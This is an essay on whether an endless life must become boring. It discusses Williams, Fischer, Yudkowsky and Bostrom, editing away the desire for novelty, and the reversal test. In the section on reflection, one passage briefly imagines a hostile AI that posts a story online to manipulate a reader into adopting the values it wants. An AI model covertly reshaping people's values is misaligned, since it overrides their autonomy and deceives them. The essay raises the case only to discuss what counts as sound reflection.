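John Martin Fischer's first reply to Williams, in a 1994 article, was that some pleasures don't wear out. If you run a marathon to prove that you can, you may never want to run another, and Fischer calls a pleasure like this self-exhausting. Good food, music and sex are repeatable if people space them out sensibly. According to Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Williams overlooked the repeatable kind and assumed that every pleasure exhausts itself. The philosopher Corliss Lamont made a similar point about water, which he had been drinking for sixty-two years and still loved.

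Fischer imagines a comfortable life that lasts forever, with good meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once a month. He grants that this leaves out much of what people care about, including love and achievement. He asks only whether someone living it would have any reason to keep living rather than die, and it is hard to believe they would have none.

If each pleasure takes a month to recover, thirty of them are enough to fill every day of an endless life. The woman who had lost her desire for new things but kept her habituation lived this way, rotating through old favourites. Fischer has shown that such a person needn't run out of enjoyment. But someone with the drive for novelty could enjoy all thirty pleasures and still want a new one.

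Tanyi and Karlander object that a future pleasure can't give me the kind of reason to live that Williams was asking for, because it is connected to me only by the fact that I will have it and has nothing to do with my character. That seems too strict. Few people would refuse a good dinner next week because it had nothing to do with their deepest projects. Gorman's objection that pleasant activities don't prevent boredom is better. Overwhelming boredom can already spoil a meal or a kiss, and if it became permanent, it might spoil all of them.

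### The library

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think that people who expect immortals to run out of projects wrongly treat projects like a library with a large but fixed stock of books. By the time you had read every interesting novel that exists today, writers would have produced many more, and you would have lived enough to find new things in the old ones. They also think it would be bizarre for someone who had made a great many friends to say that friendship had nothing left to offer, since a friendship isn't a piece of information that you extract and then possess.

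Another of their examples is medical research, since new diseases keep appearing. This example is less useful here, because a civilisation able to redesign its own minds may well have dealt with disease. The examples of novels and friends are less vulnerable to this objection.

Gorman thinks the library is a good image after all, as long as each person has their own, containing only the pursuits they could come to care about. Gorman might want very much to share a grandmother's passion for opera, listen to a great deal of it, and still never come to care about it. Even if the world offered endless pursuits, one person's library might hold only a few dozen. That person could one day be bored with life and be right that nothing was left for them.

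One way to avoid this would be to have a project that never ends. The philosopher Jeremy Wisnewski imagines a musician who wants to master every instrument and gets a fresh challenge whenever someone invents a new one. Gorman doubts that every new instrument would be interestingly different, and prefers the example of a painter who always wants to paint their best picture yet. The painter could pursue that desire for ever, through endless changes of style and subject. Gorman concludes that some people might stay interested for ever, but that nobody can tell in advance whether they are one of them. This seems right. Williams wanted to show that all immortals must get bored, but his argument supports only the weaker claim that some would, perhaps most.

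The length of these lives also matters. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin discuss people who still have projects but never start them, because there will always be time later. They reply that someone immune to aging and disease might still die in an accident, such as driving off a cliff, and they cite an estimate that such a person would live 5,775 years on average. That is enough time to read about 300,000 novels at one a week, and writers would surely publish more than that during those years. Digital minds with backup copies might last far longer. But even a person who could never die couldn't postpone everything, because some things can only be seen for a limited time, such as the pyramids before they crumble or a child's first steps.

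### Waiting to see what happens

Tanyi and Karlander think the best answer to Williams is what they call observational curiosity, a calm interest in how events will turn out. Someone who has it wants to know what people will discover next century and is content to wait. Tanyi and Karlander prefer it to the kind of curiosity that collects facts, because a person who lived for ever by avidly studying one subject after another might be changed so much by each that no stable character remained, or might become so single-minded that little character was left.

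They argue that nobody can finish satisfying this desire. Following the philosopher Neil Levy, they say that we develop the tools for understanding new knowledge only as we pursue it, so we can't picture what complete knowledge would be like. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) similarly argues that it is hard to imagine a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works ever finishing.

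At the end of their article, Tanyi and Karlander raise a serious difficulty for their own position. A desire might stop motivating someone without ever being satisfied, as when a viewer loses interest in a long-running soap opera before finding out how it ends. So an immortal could lose interest even if there were always more to find out. An immortal who mainly watches also needs other people to keep doing things worth watching, which they might not do in a world that had settled into a stable optimum.

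### Counting afternoons

An on-off switch has two states, and each extra switch doubles the total, so ten switches have 1,024 states and *n* switches have 2ⁿ. A digital mind that runs on a fixed number of switches therefore has finitely many states, and in an endless life it must eventually repeat one. The same is true of a brain if a finite piece of matter can hold only a finite amount of information, as most physicists believe.

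A mind with a finite number of possible states could go a very long time without repeating one. Passing through a billion new states every second for 10¹⁰⁰ years would take about 3 × 10¹¹⁶ states, and 400 on/off switches have more combinations than that. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells. If each were a single on/off switch, the number of possible states would have about 30 trillion digits.

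The repetition wouldn't bore anyone either. Memories are part of a mind's state, so a mind that returned to exactly the same state would remember only what it remembered the first time. People get bored when they notice that something resembles what they remember, which can happen long before any state recurs.

Suppose the woman's afternoons can differ in twenty details, each with two options, such as wind or no wind, or fish or chicken for lunch. That makes 1,048,576 different afternoons, enough for one a day for nearly 2,900 years. But if each detail affects the afternoon separately, she can learn what all of them do in 21 days by starting with one afternoon and then changing one detail at a time. If the details also interact in pairs, so that one friend's story is funny only when the other has had wine, there are 190 pairs to learn about and she needs 211 days. The remaining afternoons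 would all be different, but she would learn nothing from them. She would learn something from every afternoon only if each combination had some effect that she couldn't work out from the others.

*In Praise of Boredom* treats something as novel if there is anything left to learn from it. By that test, a world can't have more interesting states than possible states, and it may have far fewer. The number of interesting states depends on how richly the world's parts interact. Chess has only a few rules and six kinds of piece, yet people have studied it for centuries.

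### Minds that grow

Yudkowsky accepts that a mind of fixed size will use up what it can learn. His example in *Complex Novelty* is the Rubik's Cube. Someone solving their first cube can learn several deep ideas, such as that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest unchanged. They learn less from the second cube, and even a four-dimensional version probably contains nothing as fundamental. "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun," he writes. Cleverer minds learn faster, so they should run out sooner.

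But they also have more to learn. A chimpanzee can't understand the cube. Yudkowsky thinks that problems are fun when they are neither trivial nor impossible, and that learning makes some problems too easy but turns some impossible ones into merely very hard ones. Someone who has solved the cube will find it easier to invent group theory, the branch of mathematics that describes its moves. Enlarging the brain has the same effect on a larger scale.

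Whether this gives a mind enough to learn depends on how fast the mind grows. The number of problems a mind can represent roughly doubles with each unit added to its size, but Yudkowsky says the number of fun ones could grow much more slowly, perhaps only as the square of its size. Suppose a mind of size 100 has 10,000 lessons available, a mind of size 200 has 40,000, and the woman learns one a day. She runs out after about 27 years if she stays at size 100, but never runs out if she grows by one unit every 100 days. At that rate, she has learned 90,000 of the million available lessons (9%) by size 1,000, and only about 1% by size 10,000.

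If she grows ten times more slowly, though, she runs out of lessons after about 34 years, and her next unit of growth brings only 225 new ones, which have to last her 1,000 days. A larger mind would probably also learn faster. If learning speed rises in proportion to size, the faster-growing woman still never runs out, but if it rises with the square of size, she runs out soon after size 300. Yudkowsky's optimism is therefore justified only if the supply of lessons grows faster than the ability to get through them, and nobody knows whether it does. Growth also has to continue, and a limited amount of matter can't support endless growth.

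Yudkowsky offers some evidence from mathematics that deep lessons never end. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a short list of rules, and the Busy Beaver number for a given size is the longest that any machine of that size can run before it stops. For machines with one to five internal states, the numbers are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. For six, the number has at least 2,880 digits. No single program can compute the number for every size, which suggests that larger machines keep behaving in ways that no summary of smaller ones covers. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and he concedes that someone might not want to spend eternity on the odd behaviour of slightly larger Turing machines.

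One of Yudkowsky's readers can't see why solving the *n*th arbitrary mathematical problem is any better than carving the *n*th table leg. The reader expects people to learn to copy insights from one brain to another. Each insight would then be new only once for everybody, and there might not be enough natural problems (ones that nobody invented just to have something to solve). Yudkowsky's argument doesn't answer this, because it is about how much one mind could learn, not how much would still be new after others had learned it. Another reader questions the emphasis on learning. Yudkowsky had said that he might carve one table leg if it taught him something, and the reader asks whether he wouldn't carve four because he wanted a table.

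### Abolishing boredom without abolishing dullness

Bostrom takes up the same problem in *Deep Utopia*, which imagines a solved world where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. The inhabitants could easily rid themselves of the feeling of boredom, so Bostrom asks whether their lives would be boring however they felt. As the reviewer Calum Chace puts it, they could abolish boredom but not "boringness". Egan's Peer, for example, is never bored with his table legs, yet Bostrom regards his life as profoundly boring.

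Bostrom treats interestingness as one of several values a life can have, and one that might run out, as it does for the reader in his example who exhausts Shakespeare. If interest depends on how new something is compared with everything you have met before, most of the loss of interest comes very early in life. Bostrom tells his audience that his lectures will probably never be as interesting to them as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one.

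Bostrom consoles people who miss the rapid learning of childhood by pointing out that adults still learn at a higher level. Suppose a baby who knows 100 things learns 10 more in a week, while an adult who knows 100,000 learns 50. The baby's knowledge grows by 10% and the adult's by only 0.05%, but the adult has learned five times as much, and probably harder things. Bostrom also suspects that people who miss childhood miss being looked after and not knowing about bills and hospitals more than they miss learning quickly. This is reassuring about long lives, because if percentage growth is what counts, forty-year-olds have already lost nearly all of it, and few of them think this has ruined their lives.

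His cup of tea is much less rewarding than an insight into human nature, but the pleasure doesn't run out. He picks the 162,330th cup, which looks like a joke about Peer's 162,329th table leg. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* suggests why the tea is all right and the table legs aren't. It describes a British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks the dog, plays snooker and rereads Jane Austen by the fire. Tea is one small part of that life, whereas for the time being table legs are all Peer cares about.

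Bostrom thinks that if people reached a point where they could develop no further, their lives could be like "a living kaleidoscope", with patterns that keep changing under fixed rules and within fixed limits. There would be sameness at one level and endless novelty at others. Chess might be a better comparison. A kaleidoscope has enough patterns, but most people who have looked through one for ten minutes know what it does, much as the woman knows her million afternoons after 211 of them.

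According to the *Book Review*, Bostrom thinks that people who ran out of art could fairly loosen their criteria of interest and notice finer differences. In his view, the art itself wouldn't have to be interesting, because they would be using it to satisfy themselves that they weren't just wireheading. This is a large concession. If the worry is that their lives are really dull, loosening the criteria helps only if the finer differences are worth noticing.

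### The rings of defence

Bostrom relies on more than interest. The Independent reports that he sets up "five rings of defence" against futility, and in the Clearer Thinking interview he builds up a good life in similar layers. He starts with pleasure, which he thinks might be the most important thing. He adds what he calls experience texture, so that the pleasure comes from contemplating something beautiful, true or good. He then adds activities, which people can have by giving themselves artificial purposes. For example, a golfer's goal has to include using a club, because someone who only wanted the ball in the hole could carry it there.

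The last layer consists of ties to other people and to traditions, which can give people purposes they haven't simply made up for themselves. If your friend wants you to write the speech for their wedding, a machine's speech won't do, however good it is. Bostrom also expects that in a solved world, where urgent needs are gone, people would discover quieter values, such as honouring their ancestors or giving a life a beautiful shape. He compares urgent needs to the sun, which hides these values as daylight hides the stars.

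Some layers would last longer than others. Pleasure is renewable if engineers can stop it from fading, and a wedding speech doesn't have to be original to matter to the couple. Great art and deep truths are the most likely to run out. A life that had run out of them could still be pleasant, active and full of affection, so Bostrom has a good reply to anyone who thinks a long life would become worthless once its interest was used up. His reply is weaker for people who value discovery most.

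### What the reviewers said

Astral Codex Ten doubts that even the games would stay interesting. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows who has a hidden talent or which training works best. In a solved world, a computer could predict a lifter's exact result from their genes and training plan. Team games would be harder to predict, but spectators might still know the precise odds before the start. The reviewer also complains that Bostrom includes several short stories but sets none in utopia, and isn't sure of being able to write one about lives we would recognise as happy and meaningful. The reviewer likes Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones without utopia, where a climber who falls on Everest really dies, and also imagines people spending a century as Napoleon with little or no memory of who they were before. Forgetting would make everything new again, though Gorman's doubts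 about the memory pill would apply here too.

Chace doesn't believe in the solved world, because solving one problem has always revealed several more. If that continues, new things won't run out and much of the difficulty disappears. Chace admits that the past is an unreliable guide here. The pattern might also hold for practical problems but not for interesting ones. *Book Review*, on the blog Bayesian Investor, says that the long discussion of interestingness "convinced me of my confusion regarding what interestingness I value". That response is fair, because the book lists possibilities more often than it chooses between them.

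Other critics think Bostrom asks about the wrong creatures. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* points out that he considers only how humans would fare, although people who lived to see such a world would change and would want to. Yudkowsky would agree that they should, since his own answer to exhaustion depends on minds that grow. In Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Robin Hanson adds that their values would change too. He notes that Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which people in other times strongly desired, and he doubts that far more capable creatures would share the tastes of a present-day academic. Our best novels might bore them, or they might be fascinated by something that would bore us within an hour.

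## Whether to judge the change by the values held before it or after it

Hanson's point that tastes would change also applies to anyone who gives up the desire for new things. The woman at the lake may be horrified today at the thought of losing that desire, but a year after the edit she will probably say that she has never been happier and would hate to go back. Both reactions are sincere, but the edit has changed the values she judges by, so her later contentment doesn't show that her earlier horror was a mistake.

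### Before, after or on reflection

We could judge the change by the values people hold before it. One reader of *Utopic Nightmares* would find it "morally repugnant" to alter his mind so that he no longer cared about learning. By this standard he is right to refuse, and a hedonist is right to accept. This standard, though, protects whatever values people happen to have. A devout medieval villager might have been horrified to hear that her descendants would stop caring about saints' days, but few people think her horror should have bound them. And once people have lost the drive for novelty and value contentment instead, they would be right, by the same standard, not to restore that drive.

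If we judge by later values instead, an edit succeeds when the people who come out of it are glad they were changed. Almost any edit can pass this test, because an engineer can make that gladness part of the edit. For example, someone could remove the woman's love for her daughter along with her ability to regret losing it. We also can't use later values to decide whether to make her love the lake or table legs, unless we ask which version of her would be happier, and that comes close to assuming hedonism.

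A more promising standard is what she would value if she knew the facts and had thought everything through. A commenter on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, an online essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai, describes morality as what our starting values would become "in the limit of better knowledge and better reflection". This standard corrects simple mistakes, such as refusing the edit only because she wrongly thinks it would erase her memories.

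It is harder to say what counts as reflection. Another participant imagines a hostile AI that posts a story online, which inspires a reader to adopt the values the AI wants, and asks what has gone wrong if the reader's mind simply works that way. The reply is that we can object if the story lied or gave a biased picture. If it didn't, we can compare the reader with the people he might have become after hearing other arguments. Suppose a thousand copies of the woman spend ten years discussing boredom with different people. If 950 refuse the edit, and the 50 who accept it all met the same brilliant salesman, we have reason to distrust those 50. But if the copies split evenly, reflection doesn't settle whether she should accept the edit. The participant who raised the problem doubts that people's reflections would agree as much as the reply requires. Carlsmith similarly doubts that everyone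 would come to value novelty.

### Sisyphus gets what he wants

The best-known case of an edit that makes someone content comes from the philosopher Richard Taylor's *The Meaning of Life* (1967). In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill forever, and it rolls back down each time. Taylor thinks this existence is meaningless because nothing comes of the work, not because the work is hard. It would be just as pointless if the stone were a pebble. If the stones stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful temple, the work would have a point.

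Taylor then supposes that the gods, out of perverse mercy, give Sisyphus a substance that makes him long to roll stones. As soon as he gets one to the top, he wants to start on another, and he will never run out. The stones still roll back, but he now thinks he is in heaven. Taylor argues that this is better than building the temple, because once Sisyphus had finished it, he could only look at it forever, which Taylor calls "infinite boredom". He thinks migratory birds would likewise be worse off in a cage with plenty of food, because they want to fly. Taylor holds that the meaning of a life comes from within, so he judges Sisyphus's life by what Sisyphus wants now.

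This argument against the temple assumes that the gods leave Sisyphus able to get bored. They could instead have given him a different substance that made him content to admire the temple forever. That would be a stable optimum, and if loving to roll stones can make rolling them worthwhile, the same should be true of gazing at the temple. Taylor could insist that only doing things counts, but that standard would come from outside Sisyphus.

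The philosopher Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, thinks something is still missing from Sisyphus's life, because the thing he now has a passion for is worthless. On her view, a life has meaning when someone loves things that are worth loving and actively engages with them. She doubts that a passion for crosswords, or for copying out *War and Peace* by hand, is enough.

Wolf also suspects that the gods have harmed Sisyphus. She can think of only two ways anyone could find stone-rolling fulfilling. Either the drug makes him see something in it that isn't there, or it has dulled his mind so that he can't notice the futility or imagine anything better. In both cases he is worse off in at least one respect, however much better he feels.

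This doesn't defend boredom in general. Wolf supposes that the stone-rolling also scares away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community, though Sisyphus doesn't know it. She doubts that this makes his life more meaningful if he doesn't care about the community. By the same reasoning, a nurse who is bored by valuable work gets little meaning from it, and an edit that made the work absorbing would improve the nurse's life. The lake case is harder to judge because friends are worth loving, but in a replay the woman can't do anything for them that she hasn't done before.

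Parmer (2021), in *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled*, defends Sisyphus on the grounds that he achieves his goal, which is to roll the stone up the hill over and over. The activity has a point of its own, as going for a walk or playing tag does, and he might even get better at it by finding an easier path. Wolf's two explanations, that such a person is deluded or dulled, may not cover every case, since the woman at the lake need be neither.

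But Parmer's own theory gives the stable optimum less support than this suggests. On that theory, a person's life gains meaning for them as they become more fulfilled, which involves trying to do something well when this requires caring more deeply or doing more than they have so far. Parmer accepts that people who already care enough and do everything well gain no further meaning by carrying on. If the woman came to love the lake as fully as she could, her life would keep the meaning it had, but another million years there would add none. So one can take her own point of view seriously and still think that she gives something up by settling.

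If Wolf is right that some things are worth loving whatever anyone thinks of them, neither the woman's earlier values nor her later ones settle the matter. Philosophers disagree about whether there are such facts about what is worth loving. In a survey cited under Dai's essay, 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what people think, and 28% leaned the other way. Specialists in the subject were more evenly split, at 42.5% to 38.2%. A realist would still have to work out whether novelty is one of the things that matter.

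### Would more boredom be better?

People can at least check whether their horror comes from a bias towards what they are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much less reliable service than the other. Both groups chose among the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the group with reliable service and 58% of the other group preferred what they already had, and fewer than 6% of either group preferred what the other had. The woman's answers before and after the edit may differ because she similarly favours whatever she is used to at the time.

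When someone thinks it would be bad to change some quantity in one direction, Bostrom and Ord's test is to ask whether changing it in the other direction would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level happens to be the best one nearby, since most levels of most things could be improved on. Bostrom and Ord designed the test for proposals to raise intelligence, and one of the objections they address is that cleverer people might get bored more quickly.

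Suppose a dial from 0 to 100 sets how easily people get bored, and the average person is at 60. Someone who thinks 55 would be worse should also consider 65, where people would abandon more books halfway through and tire of their friends sooner. That might be worse too, in which case they should explain why 60 is right.

Much depends on whether the change affects the pain of boredom or the desire for new things. Hardly anyone would want boredom to be more painful, and it is hard to see why its present level of pain should be exactly right. But many people would like to be more curious. Someone who would welcome a stronger desire for new things and dreads a weaker one passes the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord make a similar allowance for the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes giving parents more control over their children's traits but seems to think that parents already have too much.

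Someone who wants to defend 60 can make several arguments. Evolution may have tuned our boredom, but for a different environment. Changing the level might disrupt jobs, schools and marriages, but only once. Risk is a stronger argument, because a level set too low would be harder to correct than one set too high. People at 65 would complain and ask for their old setting back, while people at 0 probably wouldn't.

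Another reply is that our level of boredom suits our other values. A violinist has to tolerate thousands of hours of practice but also get tired of playing badly. With her boredom dial at 90, she might never learn her scales, and at 10 she might never move on from them. Our level of 60 suits us because people take up pursuits that match how easily they get bored. But people who had grown up at 40 would have found pursuits to match that level, and 60 would seem unbearably restless to them. The reply therefore gives people today a reason not to change their level suddenly, but it gives the designers of new minds little reason to choose 60.

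To deal with such replies, Bostrom and Ord add a second test, which we can adapt to boredom. A chemical in the water is about to push everyone from 60 to 65, so doctors give people a permanent treatment that lowers them by 5. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and everyone will drift down to 55 unless someone puts it back. If no one would want to do that, 55 seems better than 60, and people should take the treatment even if there had never been a chemical.

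This is persuasive for a cut of five points, at least if the dial controls only the ache of boredom. But twelve such cuts would bring people to 0. If the dial controls the desire for new things, the people making each decision care less about novelty than those who made the previous one, so by the last few rounds people are judging the change by values that earlier rounds altered. Bostrom and Ord concede that their original test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, since a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best level. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they believe, and that the people it is aimed at have a reply that Bostrom and Ord overlooked. The test supports reducing boredom a little much better than it supports abolishing it.

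### Complex values and simple futures

In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Dai argues that people who judge by their present values, after careful thought, wouldn't necessarily keep the drive for novelty everywhere, even though human values seem too varied for a single repeated experience to satisfy.

Dai imagines an alien who has all the values of a typical human, plus a far stronger desire to fill the universe with orgasmium. As long as he can't act on that desire, he lives much like a human. If he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe will become very simple, even though his values are at least as complex as ours.

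Humans may be somewhat like the alien. Most of our desires seem easy to satisfy with a galaxy's resources, so the few that keep growing with resources would shape most of the future. Suppose friendship, art and discovery are together worth at most 100 points, and one planet can supply them all, while bliss is worth 1 point per planet without limit. People with only one planet would devote it to friendship, art and discovery, but people with a billion would devote one to those things and fill the rest with bliss. If they filled that last planet with bliss too, they would lose only 99 points out of about a billion.

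Dai points out that this assumes we add the values together. If we multiply them instead, giving up the varied planet reduces the total to zero, though one such planet is still enough. Dai isn't sure which human values keep growing with resources. Novelty might be one of them, since minds that never stopped learning could use any amount of matter. If it isn't, even people who cherish novelty might choose a future that is nearly all repetition.

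### What people say when asked

The most famous question of this kind is about the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine gives you whatever experiences you like, and while plugged in, you believe they are real. Buscicchi (2021) explains in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* that for decades most philosophers thought this example refuted hedonism about well-being. Experiments have since made it look much less decisive.

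In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking small groups of students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could either stay or return to reality. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he told them they were really prisoners, 87% chose to stay, and when he told them they were really rich artists in Monaco, half did. If people cared above all about contact with reality, far more should have chosen to leave. De Brigard thought they preferred the life they were used to. They may also have wanted to stay with people they loved, even after learning that those people weren't real.

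Dan Weijers followed this up in 2014 and found that 84% of his participants refused to plug in to the machine in Nozick's version. He then described a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither option was the familiar one. Participants were almost evenly split on what the stranger should do. They were also choosing for somebody else, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that about half of their participants would take a pill that gave them experiences like the machine's, while fewer than a third would enter the machine.

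These studies suggest that horror at an altered life is partly a reaction to its strangeness and to the idea of being wired to a machine. They provide less evidence about novelty, since Nozick's machine could provide a new adventure every day. Preferring what one is used to also isn't always a mistake. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that people may grow fond of what they have. The woman may be attached to her curiosity for this reason. If so, her attachment gives her a reason to keep it, but doesn't show that everyone should keep theirs.

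*Philosophy Now* reported in 2006 that 72% of people in a GfK NOP poll for the BBC series *The Happiness Formula* would not take a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side-effects. But 81% wanted the government to aim for the greatest happiness rather than the greatest wealth, so most of those who would refuse the drug must still have thought happiness mattered. The magazine paraphrases the question and doesn't report how many people were polled, or whether the question specified how happy the drug would make them or for how long. Some people may not have believed in a drug without side-effects, and others may have been happy enough already. The question also wasn't about boredom, and a person could refuse a drug for happiness and still be glad never to feel bored in a waiting room again.

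### Trying the edit first

The choice would be less frightening if people could undo it, as they could with the direct control over boredom imagined in *Utopic Nightmares*. But someone who had switched off their desire for new things would have little reason to switch it back on, and might never do so even though they could.

A designer could instead make the edit wear off after a month. The woman would then decide again, with her old values and a memory of the month, so she would know much more than she does now. She should probably wait a while before deciding, because the month might leave her with a craving for the lake, as drugs can make people want things they no longer enjoy. Even then, she couldn't learn from one month what she would miss in ten thousand years.

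A temporary edit also favours her earlier values. On the last day of the month, she wants another afternoon at the lake and would keep the edit if she could, so someone has to lock the timer in advance to stop her.

It helps if adults edit only themselves, because they can consent. Yudkowsky wrote a list of proposed rights in about 2005, which is quoted in the discussion under Dai's essay. One is a right not to have the range of values you might come to hold narrowed by an outside process that doesn't share your moral premises. A ruler who sent everyone to the lake would violate this right, but a woman who chose to go there would not. Another is a right to be "noticeably unique within a local world", which would rule out a society of identical people. But new minds can't consent beforehand to any setting, including ours.

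If people choose individually, some will keep exploring, so the future needn't be as empty as Yudkowsky fears. But those who give up the drive for novelty may never regain it. If 1% of those who still have it give it up each century and nobody returns to it, about 37% of the original population will have it after 100 centuries, and fewer than 1% after 500. New people could replace those who gave it up if their parents or designers kept giving them the drive.

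Philosophy Now reports that Bostrom recommends going slowly with such changes "until we have the wisdom to do it right". People who wait can still choose the edit later, and someone who expects to live a million years would lose only 0.01% of that life by waiting a century. A person who is miserably bored today can't wait that long, but may only need an edit that removes the unpleasant feeling of boredom and leaves curiosity intact. There is much less reason to delay that edit, because someone who still wants new things can notice that it was a mistake and ask to reverse it.
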